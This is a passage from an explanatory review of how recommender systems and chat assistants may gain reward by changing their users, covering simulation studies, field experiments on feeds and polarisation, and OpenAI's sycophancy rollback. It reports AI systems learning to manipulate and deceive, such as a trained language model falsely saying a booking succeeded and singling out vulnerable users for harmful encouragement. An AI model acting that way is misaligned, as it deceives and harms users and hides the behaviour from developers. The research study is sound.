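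Estimating what she would have said raises a further difficulty. Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon, so that the new player loses and wants to buy it. To stop this, designers might tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. Suppose a sword and a mace are equally good but the mace costs more. Losing to a mace makes the player rank it higher and also teaches him how to use one. The two changes always occur together, so the system never sees a player who has gained the skill and kept his old ranking. It may attribute the purchase to his skill, predict that he would buy the mace even with his old ranking, and go on matching new players with opponents who carry one. To estimate the counterfactual, the system must separate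 consumption capital from taste, and it often can't do that from records of choices.

### Whether the starting values matter

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong proposed an informal test for an honest learning process, which is that the values people end up with shouldn't depend sensitively on the values the system started with. Nobody has to identify the fact to apply this test.

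Multiplying every number in the doctor function by 20 doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. But the child who knows that her parents will disagree now gets 20 from asking her father and 10 from asking her mother, so she becomes a doctor instead of a banker. If her parents were certain to agree, the change wouldn't affect which career she learned was right. So when a change that shouldn't matter has a large effect, it is a sign that the learner is choosing the result.

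The test would catch a system that turned people into fanatics for whichever value was easiest to satisfy. As Armstrong points out, it fails if the system turns them into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, because systems with very different starting values would all gain from doing that. One could check what the yes-men then agreed to, which might still vary with the starting values. But if every version of the system gained from making people easy to please, they would all push in the same direction and the test would not detect it. The test can also raise a false alarm. A small difference in what the town offers may decide whether the newcomer becomes a sailor or a theatre lover, even if nobody is trying to change her.

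People also need protection from systems whose reward function is already fixed. A commenter on "Learning and manipulating learning" imagines an agent that is rewarded for how often its human teacher smiles. The agent can't rig this reward function, because it is fixed, but it could still raise its reward by injecting the teacher with a drug that makes her smile. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health was in much the same position, because its objective, her future satisfaction, was also fixed.

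## Why a recommender system may gain by changing its users

A recommender system usually has a fixed reward function too, such as one point for each click. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that such a system can earn more reward by changing its users than by learning what they like. The way to get the most clicks, he wrote, is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because the system can then offer items the user will probably click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage.

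### The steps of Russell's argument

Russell assumes that the system is rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, report that some platforms maximise predicted engagement, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. But a feed can rank items by predicted engagement without being rewarded for how users engage later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs a formula that Facebook introduced in 2018, which had no term for the user's later behaviour. It multiplied the probability of each response to a post, such as a like or a comment, by a weight that engineers had set by hand, and added up the results. It then adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person who posted the item, apparently to favour friends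 and family even if this meant fewer clicks.

The argument also requires that some users be easier to predict or satisfy than others. The system benefits from producing users who click a lot on something it can supply, whereas a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but brings it no benefit. The argument applies as well to keen gardeners as to political extremists. People are also hard to predict in general. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at less than 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it also makes it hard for a system to detect that an article it showed in March led to a few more clicks in June.

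What the system shows must also affect what its users become. The forum questioner accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system could do this, but doubts that it is happening now. Changing people is difficult, so the gain from doing it may be tiny compared with the gain from offering them what they already like. The questioner adds that introducing someone to a new channel can lead to many more clicks without changing what she wants, because she has only learned that the channel exists. A commenter thinks the line between preferences and information is thin, and asks on which side of it a disagreement about abortion would fall. The system gets the same reward for a click whether it comes from new information or a new taste.

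Finally, Russell's explanation requires training to find a policy that changes people, and to favour it because it changes them. Another commenter suspects that training would favour extreme political content even if it had no effect on anybody's views, because it gets immediate clicks. If so, a feed full of extreme content is poor evidence for Russell's explanation. To test the explanation, one would have to know what the system would have learned to show if its users could not change.

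### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning algorithm takes advantage of its effect on people. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. This change can be good. For example, people install collision-warning devices because the warnings help drivers avoid the predicted collisions, which makes the predictions false.

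A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like or by changing who uses it. Suppose 50 people click on 40% of what they see and another 50 click on 10%, for an average of 25%. If 40 of the less interested people stop using the service, the average rises to 35% although nobody's preferences have changed. Total clicks fall, so whether the system gains depends on how its developers measure success.

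Krueger and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a system can have an incentive to behave in some way. The incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. A news feed that learns only from today's clicks may perform better next month if it drives some users away, but nothing in its training connects the two, so the incentive is present but hidden. Russell's argument, if its assumptions hold, shows only that an incentive is present.

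The researchers built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. A learner fails the test if it makes bad predictions to get an easier task.

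The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did in the last round, defecting earns it 0.5 more in this round and 1 less in the next. The researchers told it to maximise only the present reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its future situation, as a recommender would if it spent a week making a user easier to please.

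Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. Then the researchers added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learning algorithm. It trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often failed the tests, even though the reward was the same. An agent that has been cooperating for a while scores 0 in a round and one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so the tuning process copies the cooperator. Selection therefore favors agents whose earlier actions led to higher scores later, even though each agent still ignores the future.

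Selection over longer periods can't be the whole explanation, because some populations failed even when they were compared after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that learners can also exploit a correlation. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperating looks better. They tested this using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, with no population and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. They had to pick favourable starting conditions to get this result, and without them the agent always learned to defect. Even so, setting a system's horizon to one step doesn't guarantee that it will behave myopically.

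Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then helps the next learner to arrive and gains nothing itself. This reduced failures in both tests almost to the level of ordinary training, but agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were 10 learners and a comparison after every round.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in similar articles. Users became more likely to return if the top article interested them, and less likely if it didn't. The recommender learned to predict which article a user would choose. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster.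 After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, those with population-based training had caused more change than the others if that accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below.

Context swapping did not help here. As the copies of the environment drift apart, the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another, and a learner that keeps moving can't adapt to either. This seriously limits the method, because real groups of users also differ. The simulation is crude, as its designers admit. They built the change in interests into it, so it can only show that a training method increases such change. The pattern also depended on the mix of users changing faster than each user's interests, so it is a weaker guide to a platform whose users rarely leave.

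Hiding a system's incentive to change preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. Suppose a good article would persuade a woman to stop eating meat. A system with an incentive to preserve her preferences would gain by hiding the article from her. A system with no incentive either way would treat it like any other article, and she might read it and change her mind. Krueger and colleagues often prefer no incentive, because people should be free to change their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence. But hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, so the system may still change people by accident. Penalizing preference change, by contrast, could give a system a reason to hide the article.

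### User tampering

The recommender in that simulation was a simple predictor. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) instead examines systems that use reinforcement learning to plan a series of recommendations. It describes two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because he saw his friends in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but only the first is likely to read an article about federal politics. A model of the problem therefore needs a variable for the interests that the records don't capture.

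Kasirzadeh and Evans include this variable in a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. Let $A_t$ be the recommendation at step $t$, $S_t$ the record of the user's recent clicks, $\theta_t$ her hidden interests and $R_t$ the reward. One route from a recommendation to reward is the one designers intend:

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t$$

The system recommends something she likes and she clicks on it. Another route passes through what she will like later:

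$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

If the system can gain more by this second route, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable". They call it "exploited" only if the system learns a different policy from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The forum discussion lacked this comparison, which distinguishes a feed that shows extreme content because it is popular from one that shows it because it changes users' preferences.

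Tampering of this kind differs from rigging a learning process, in which the learner influences which reward function it ends up with, as the child does when she asks her mother about careers. The recommender's reward function stays fixed at one point per click, and the user is part of its environment. Some proposed remedies for reward tampering require that the hidden variable leave no trace in what the system observes. A recommender can't meet this condition because it has to observe clicks to learn anything.

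In their simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever she sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing ones rises, to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists are unaffected. These effects are based on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

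Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning, this time giving almost full weight to future rewards. It learned a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles to identify which group they belonged to. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users with more extreme starting views than any in its training. It showed centrists what they already liked. They serve as a rough control because their preferences couldn't change.

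This likely gets more clicks because the early loss is smaller than the later gain. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise a strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to 75%, showing them instead of left-wing ones would lose 8 × 0.3, or 2.4 clicks. The 15 left-wing articles in the second half would then bring in 15 × 0.35, or 5.25 extra clicks.

Yet a much simpler policy did about as well. It made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since their system repeatedly learned to tamper when it could have earned similar rewards with little tampering. The result also suggests that tampering added little reward, even in a world designed to make it possible. The comparison isn't clean, because a third of the random recommendations would come from the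 opposing source and so polarise users too.

They deliberately used a basic form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Industrial systems tend to use versions based on neural networks, which lack that guarantee. The simulation therefore shows that tampering can be the best policy, but not whether a commercial system would discover it from noisy data about millions of people.

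### How far ahead the system looks

Consider a person whose reward function can change once, irreversibly, and a system that scores each step by the reward function she has at the time. Reinforcement learning on clicks does this implicitly, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average attainable without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

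Changing a user can benefit a recommender system because the losses are temporary and the gains continue. Suppose a reader clicks on three articles a day. A news app could spend 10 days showing her material that gets only one click a day but gradually changes her views, after which she would click on five articles a day. The app would lose 20 clicks during the change and then gain two a day, so it would break even on day 20. A system that maximizes total clicks would therefore change her views if its horizon were 30 days, but not if it were 10.

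The theorem doesn't give the required length of the horizon, which could be longer than any company would plan for if the change were slow or the gain small. It also doesn't imply that the change is bad. The same numbers could describe a language app that puts a beginner through 10 dull days of drills, after which she enjoys reading in Spanish. Carroll and colleagues stress that changing the story behind such a model can reverse our view of the influence while the mathematics stays the same.

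A system that looks only one step ahead can also cause harm, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks today, but the reader is disappointed and trusts the site less from then on. Suppose she would click on four articles every day if shown ordinary ones, but if shown clickbait, she would click on five the first day and two a day after that. The table shows her total clicks alongside those of the reader whose views the app could change.

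| Horizon | Views left alone | Views changed | Ordinary articles | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 days | 30 | 10 | 40 | 23 |
| 20 days | 60 | 60 | 80 | 43 |
| 30 days | 90 | 110 | 120 | 63 |

A longer horizon protects the second reader but endangers the first. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a way of changing people that takes ten. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

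In the clickbait case, a long horizon helps only because the reader's disappointment eventually leads her to click less. If she felt worse but clicked just as much, like the heroin user who takes larger doses as his euphoria falls, the system would gain nothing by dropping clickbait, however long its horizon.

### Long horizons in deployed systems

All these results come from models and simulations, so measuring how much recommendations change people will require experiments on real users. But companies do train recommenders to maximise more than the next click. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, *RecoMind* (2025) compared a policy trained to maximise reward over a whole session with one that always picked the best next item. The session-level policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%, and the number watched for at least 10 seconds by 15.81%.

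Other systems aim at effects over weeks or longer, with smaller reported gains. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system trained on the long-term value of the relationship between a user and the people whose videos she watches. In late 2024, the system raised average watch time on the short-video app Kuaishou by 0.131% and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, by 0.021%. The paper describes even this as highly significant for an app of that size. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, that considers whether users would return to a saved Pin within a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream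 Rewards Learning* (2026) reports further tests at Pinterest, in which rewarding the home feed for users' later activity increased both short-term and long-term engagement over three to four weeks.

Some large platforms have tested systems that gain from effects beyond the next click, but this doesn't establish that any of them gains by changing preferences, a possibility the forum's author doubted. People may watch more of a session because the system has learned which videos go well together, or because the early videos gave them a taste for the later ones. Applying Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation would require knowing what the system would have learned if tastes couldn't change. The longer-term gains are small, which may mean that slow effects on users are hard to exploit, though the platforms and measures differ too much for a firm comparison.

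A company can also have a longer horizon than its algorithm. Testing several versions of a recommender for a month and keeping the one with the most engagement resembles population-based training. Each version keeps the same users throughout the test, so it benefits from any change it has caused in them, which context swapping would prevent. Krueger and colleagues didn't study this case, but their results suggest that month-long tests could select for influence on users even if each version is trained only to get the next click. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, to reveal slow harms, and to publish the results. If a company used those experiments only to pick the version with the most engagement after a year, it would be selecting over an even longer horizon.

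## Evidence on recommender systems and their users

The users in those simulations changed because researchers had programmed them to change. Researchers who study real people have to find out whether those people change at all, and what people see and click is much easier to record than what they want. Recommenders clearly affect what people see and click. There is less evidence about whether they affect what people want, and what it shows depends on whether researchers measured a rating, a habit, an attitude or a taste.

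### Ratings that influence ratings

Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching, and the ratings a recommender displayed shifted the ratings they gave. The researchers treat this as anchoring, the effect Ariely and colleagues produced with social security numbers. A predicted rating is more informative than a social security number, though, so an undecided viewer could reasonably give it some weight.

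The outcome here is the rating the viewer reports. She may have enjoyed the programme more because of the number she saw, or she may have enjoyed it just as much as she otherwise would have but given it a different number of stars. A rating given straight afterwards can't show which happened, or whether she would want to watch the programme again next month.

Showing users predicted ratings distorts the evidence the system learns from. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but the system shows her a prediction of 5 and she gives it 4. The system records an error of one star when its real error was two, and it builds its next prediction on the 4. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, report that recommendations influence what people do with their money as well as their ratings, and investigate whether displaying ratings differently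 would reduce the bias.

### Habits that outlast a payment

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) measured use instead of ratings. In 2020 the researchers studied how about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tried two interventions, paying people for a limited time to reduce their use and letting them set limits on their own future screen time.

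People kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is habit forming. The limits also reduced use substantially. Someone who always followed her plans would not need a limit, so this suggests that many participants were in Alice's position when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests.

Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems made worse by habit account for about a third of participants' social media use (Brookings policy brief, 2026), or about 50 minutes a day for someone who spends 150 minutes on these apps. The estimate depends on the model as well as the data.

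People were also inattentive to habit formation and only partly aware of their self-control problems. In this they resemble the myopic woman in the restaurant example, to whom Spinnewyn's proof about shadow prices doesn't apply.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the recommender. It changed how much people used the apps, not how the apps ranked posts, and the apps included web browsers, which don't generally rank a feed. Friends, notifications and boredom could all sustain the same habit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that using these products makes people use them more later, but much weaker evidence about how much the choice of posts contributes.

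### Engagement and what people say they want

A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement treats clicks, replies and viewing time as revealed preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared these with stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

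The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the judgements of the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
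| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. So the algorithm increased use while showing people political tweets that they said they wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. These were reactions to single tweets, which people could have had without any change in their lasting preferences.

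Milli and colleagues built feeds from stated preferences by picking, for each user, the ten tweets out of about twenty that the user had said they most wanted. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they dropped tweets from the other political side. They contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the user's opponents. The pool was small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of it, so a platform with thousands of posts to choose from might do better.

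Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a broader measure of what people care about. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and estimated which of these values each post expressed. They compared each person's ranking with the values in their feed, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

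The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies tended slightly toward posts that conflicted with theirs, and X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post she detests may therefore get more posts like it. This could continue for years without changing her values, because the algorithm counts her objections as a sign of interest. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their data on people's own engagement came from only 149 participants.

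People may not need an engagement ranking to enjoy a feed, either. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a ranking that demoted very frequent posters and probably toxic posts. The last reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they still enjoyed the platform.

### Political attitudes

Russell worried about political views, and researchers have tested these more than other outcomes. Most of their surveys measure attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable views of something and usually mix beliefs with values.

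During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The results, published in 2023, showed that the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes (recounted in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). The natural conclusion was that ranking affects what people view without changing what they think.

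Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for video in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

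The slanted system raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Attitudes hardly moved on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). One of the few significant effects was a shift of 0.03 among conservatives in one of the experiments on the minimum wage, equivalent to 12% of them moving one step on every five-point question. Moderates who started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05 in the same experiment. A fourth experiment assigned people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and it showed no polarising effect either.

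An insensitive survey probably doesn't explain this. Moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with measurably different views from those who started with a conservative one, so a single video could persuade people. The mix of recommendations they saw afterwards had little further effect.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the kind of posts people saw rather than which political side the posts came from. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days of ordinary use, participants spent seven days with a browser extension that moved such posts down the feed for some and added more of them for others.

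People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the rise in American partisan hostility. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The feeds also changed people's anger and sadness by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while they were reading, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey after the experiment. That survey came only a day after the feeds returned to normal, so the change in warmth may have faded soon afterwards too.

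The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues lasted longer and tested the algorithm X was using. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

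| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are significant. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

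These outcomes are attitudes and beliefs about current events. Someone could think worse of the investigations because she read new claims about them, true or false, while caring about the rule of law as much as before. The change in policy priorities is closer to a change in what people value, but a person who reads more about crime may rank it higher because she now believes there is more of it. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

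### Weeks, years and the accounts people follow

A null result over a few weeks is compatible with either a large effect or no effect over several years. Suppose a feed moves someone's view of the minimum wage by 0.002 a week on the scale that Liu and colleagues used. After seven weeks, the view has moved by 0.014. Their first three experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04, so a seven-week experiment of similar size and sensitivity would probably miss this change. If the weekly changes add up, the view will have moved by 0.31 after three years, almost a third of the scale. But if half of the accumulated change fades every week, the view will never move by more than 0.004. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to keep people in different feeds for much longer, or question them again some months after the experiment.

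In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube study, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. They also can't rule out effects on small groups of especially susceptible people, which an average would hide.

The experiment on X suggests another reason why switching an algorithm off may reveal little. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, with 11.7% following at least one, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They could then keep seeing posts from those accounts after the algorithm was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9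 percentage points higher for people who had used the algorithmic feed than for those who hadn't.

A chronological feed is a poor substitute for Carroll and colleagues' baseline of natural preference change, because a person who switches the ranking off after five years still follows the accounts she found through it and holds whatever opinions she formed while reading them. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram measured the effects of leaving a ranked feed, so they can't show what effects the feed had already had.

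Following an account is also a choice, and the list of accounts a reader follows doesn't show why she chose them. The algorithm may only have made a conservative reader aware of a writer, or his posts may have given her a taste for that kind of writing.

There is also reason for caution about the X result, because the algorithmic feed was the default. People on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it, and they may react differently from other users to political posts. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

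None of these designs measures how ranking changes what people write. If a ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write angrier ones, and Milli and colleagues point out that these will reach chronological feeds too. When an experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else still writes for the algorithm. Both groups in the experiment read those posts, so comparing the groups misses this effect.

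A sceptic can fairly say that researchers looked for large changes in political views and mostly didn't find them. Even a deliberately slanted video recommender barely moved opinion when people used it for an hour or less. Three months without ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on attitudes, and the effects on X are about a tenth of a standard deviation. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people often reach extreme videos through subscriptions and external links, which suggests that many were looking for them.

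The same X experiment can also support a more worried view. It found that an ordinary commercial feed had an effect in seven weeks, and switching the algorithm off didn't undo it. In a 2018 experiment, deactivating Facebook altogether reduced political polarisation, perhaps because it removed the accounts people followed as well as the ranking. Earlier null results therefore seem to have been less reassuring than they looked. But the evidence doesn't yet show that feeds transform people's politics. Showing that would require evidence of effects that build up over years. No randomised experiment described here has measured such effects, and nobody has shown that they don't fade.

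### Whether the system had anything to gain

Even a large and lasting change in attitudes wouldn't confirm Russell's argument, because the system must also earn more reward from the changed users.

People in the reranking experiment became colder towards the other party even though no algorithm had learned to make them so. Researchers had chosen which posts to move. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts in either direction, although they allow that a larger study might find a small one. There is therefore no good evidence that making users more hostile would have increased engagement over a week.

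On X, engagement and conservative opinions rose together, which looks more like the pattern Russell described. But posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and people would probably use a feed of popular posts more even if it never changed their minds. The political slant could have come from which posts happened to be popular, or from decisions by the platform's owner. It may also long predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016. Outside researchers can't apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploitation to X, because they would have to repeat its training with users whose opinions stayed fixed.

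Such an incentive is more plausible for habits. A habit leads directly to more use, which platforms reward, whereas it is not obvious why a more conservative user would click more. Brookings reports that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That finding concerns what people at the companies did. To test whether a ranking algorithm also learned to build habits without anyone asking it to, researchers would need to compare what it shows people whose habits are still forming with what it shows people whose habits are settled.

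## Evidence on conversational assistants

A conversational assistant writes its own answers and can fit each one to the person who asked, whereas a feed can only choose among posts other people have written. Users often rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train on those ratings.

### What a thumbs-up rewards

A user rates an answer after reading it, so the rating also reflects the answer's effect on her. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she owes her sister an apology. An answer that helps her see her sister's side may annoy her tonight, even if she is glad of it next week. An answer that convinces her she did nothing wrong can earn an immediate thumbs-up because it changes the judgement she uses to rate it. A recommender benefits from influencing a user only after she has changed, so a short horizon gives some protection. With an assistant, the influence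 and the rating happen in the same step, so even a myopic system can gain.

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with, flatters or validates its users too much. Assistants were sycophantic before they were trained on user ratings, because paid judges also tend to like agreement. But the model usually has no information about a paid judge, whereas a user may have told it a great deal about herself.

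In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what can happen when a language model is trained on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

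| Setting | What the model learned to do | What this changed in the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| User wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage it | Little, since the user already wanted to |
| User asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip | Beliefs about the booking or the trip |
| User is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | Beliefs, and then what the user did |
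| User asks a political question | Agree, however extreme the user's view | Nothing that the simulation tracked |

None of these strategies required a lasting change in what the user wanted. A false belief or a moment's approval was enough.

In a further test, only 2% of the users in the first setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose these users approve of harmful answers 90% of the time and honest ones 30% of the time, while the other 98% approve of harmful answers 20% of the time and honest ones 70% of the time. Giving everyone honest answers gets 69.2% approval, and giving everyone harmful answers gets 21.4%. A model that tells the groups apart gets 70.4%. Its approval among the majority stays the same, and a developer watching the average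 would see a small improvement.

The remedies were mostly ineffective. Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started steering people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

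The researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people have them. It also provides little evidence about slow influence, because training became unstable when they tried conversations of up to ten steps.

About five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the users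 who tried it early seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

This supports the first half of the argument, that user ratings can push a model towards agreeing with users. But several things changed at once, so the account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also doesn't establish that users' beliefs or preferences changed, which would require experiments on people.

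### Advice that takes the user's side

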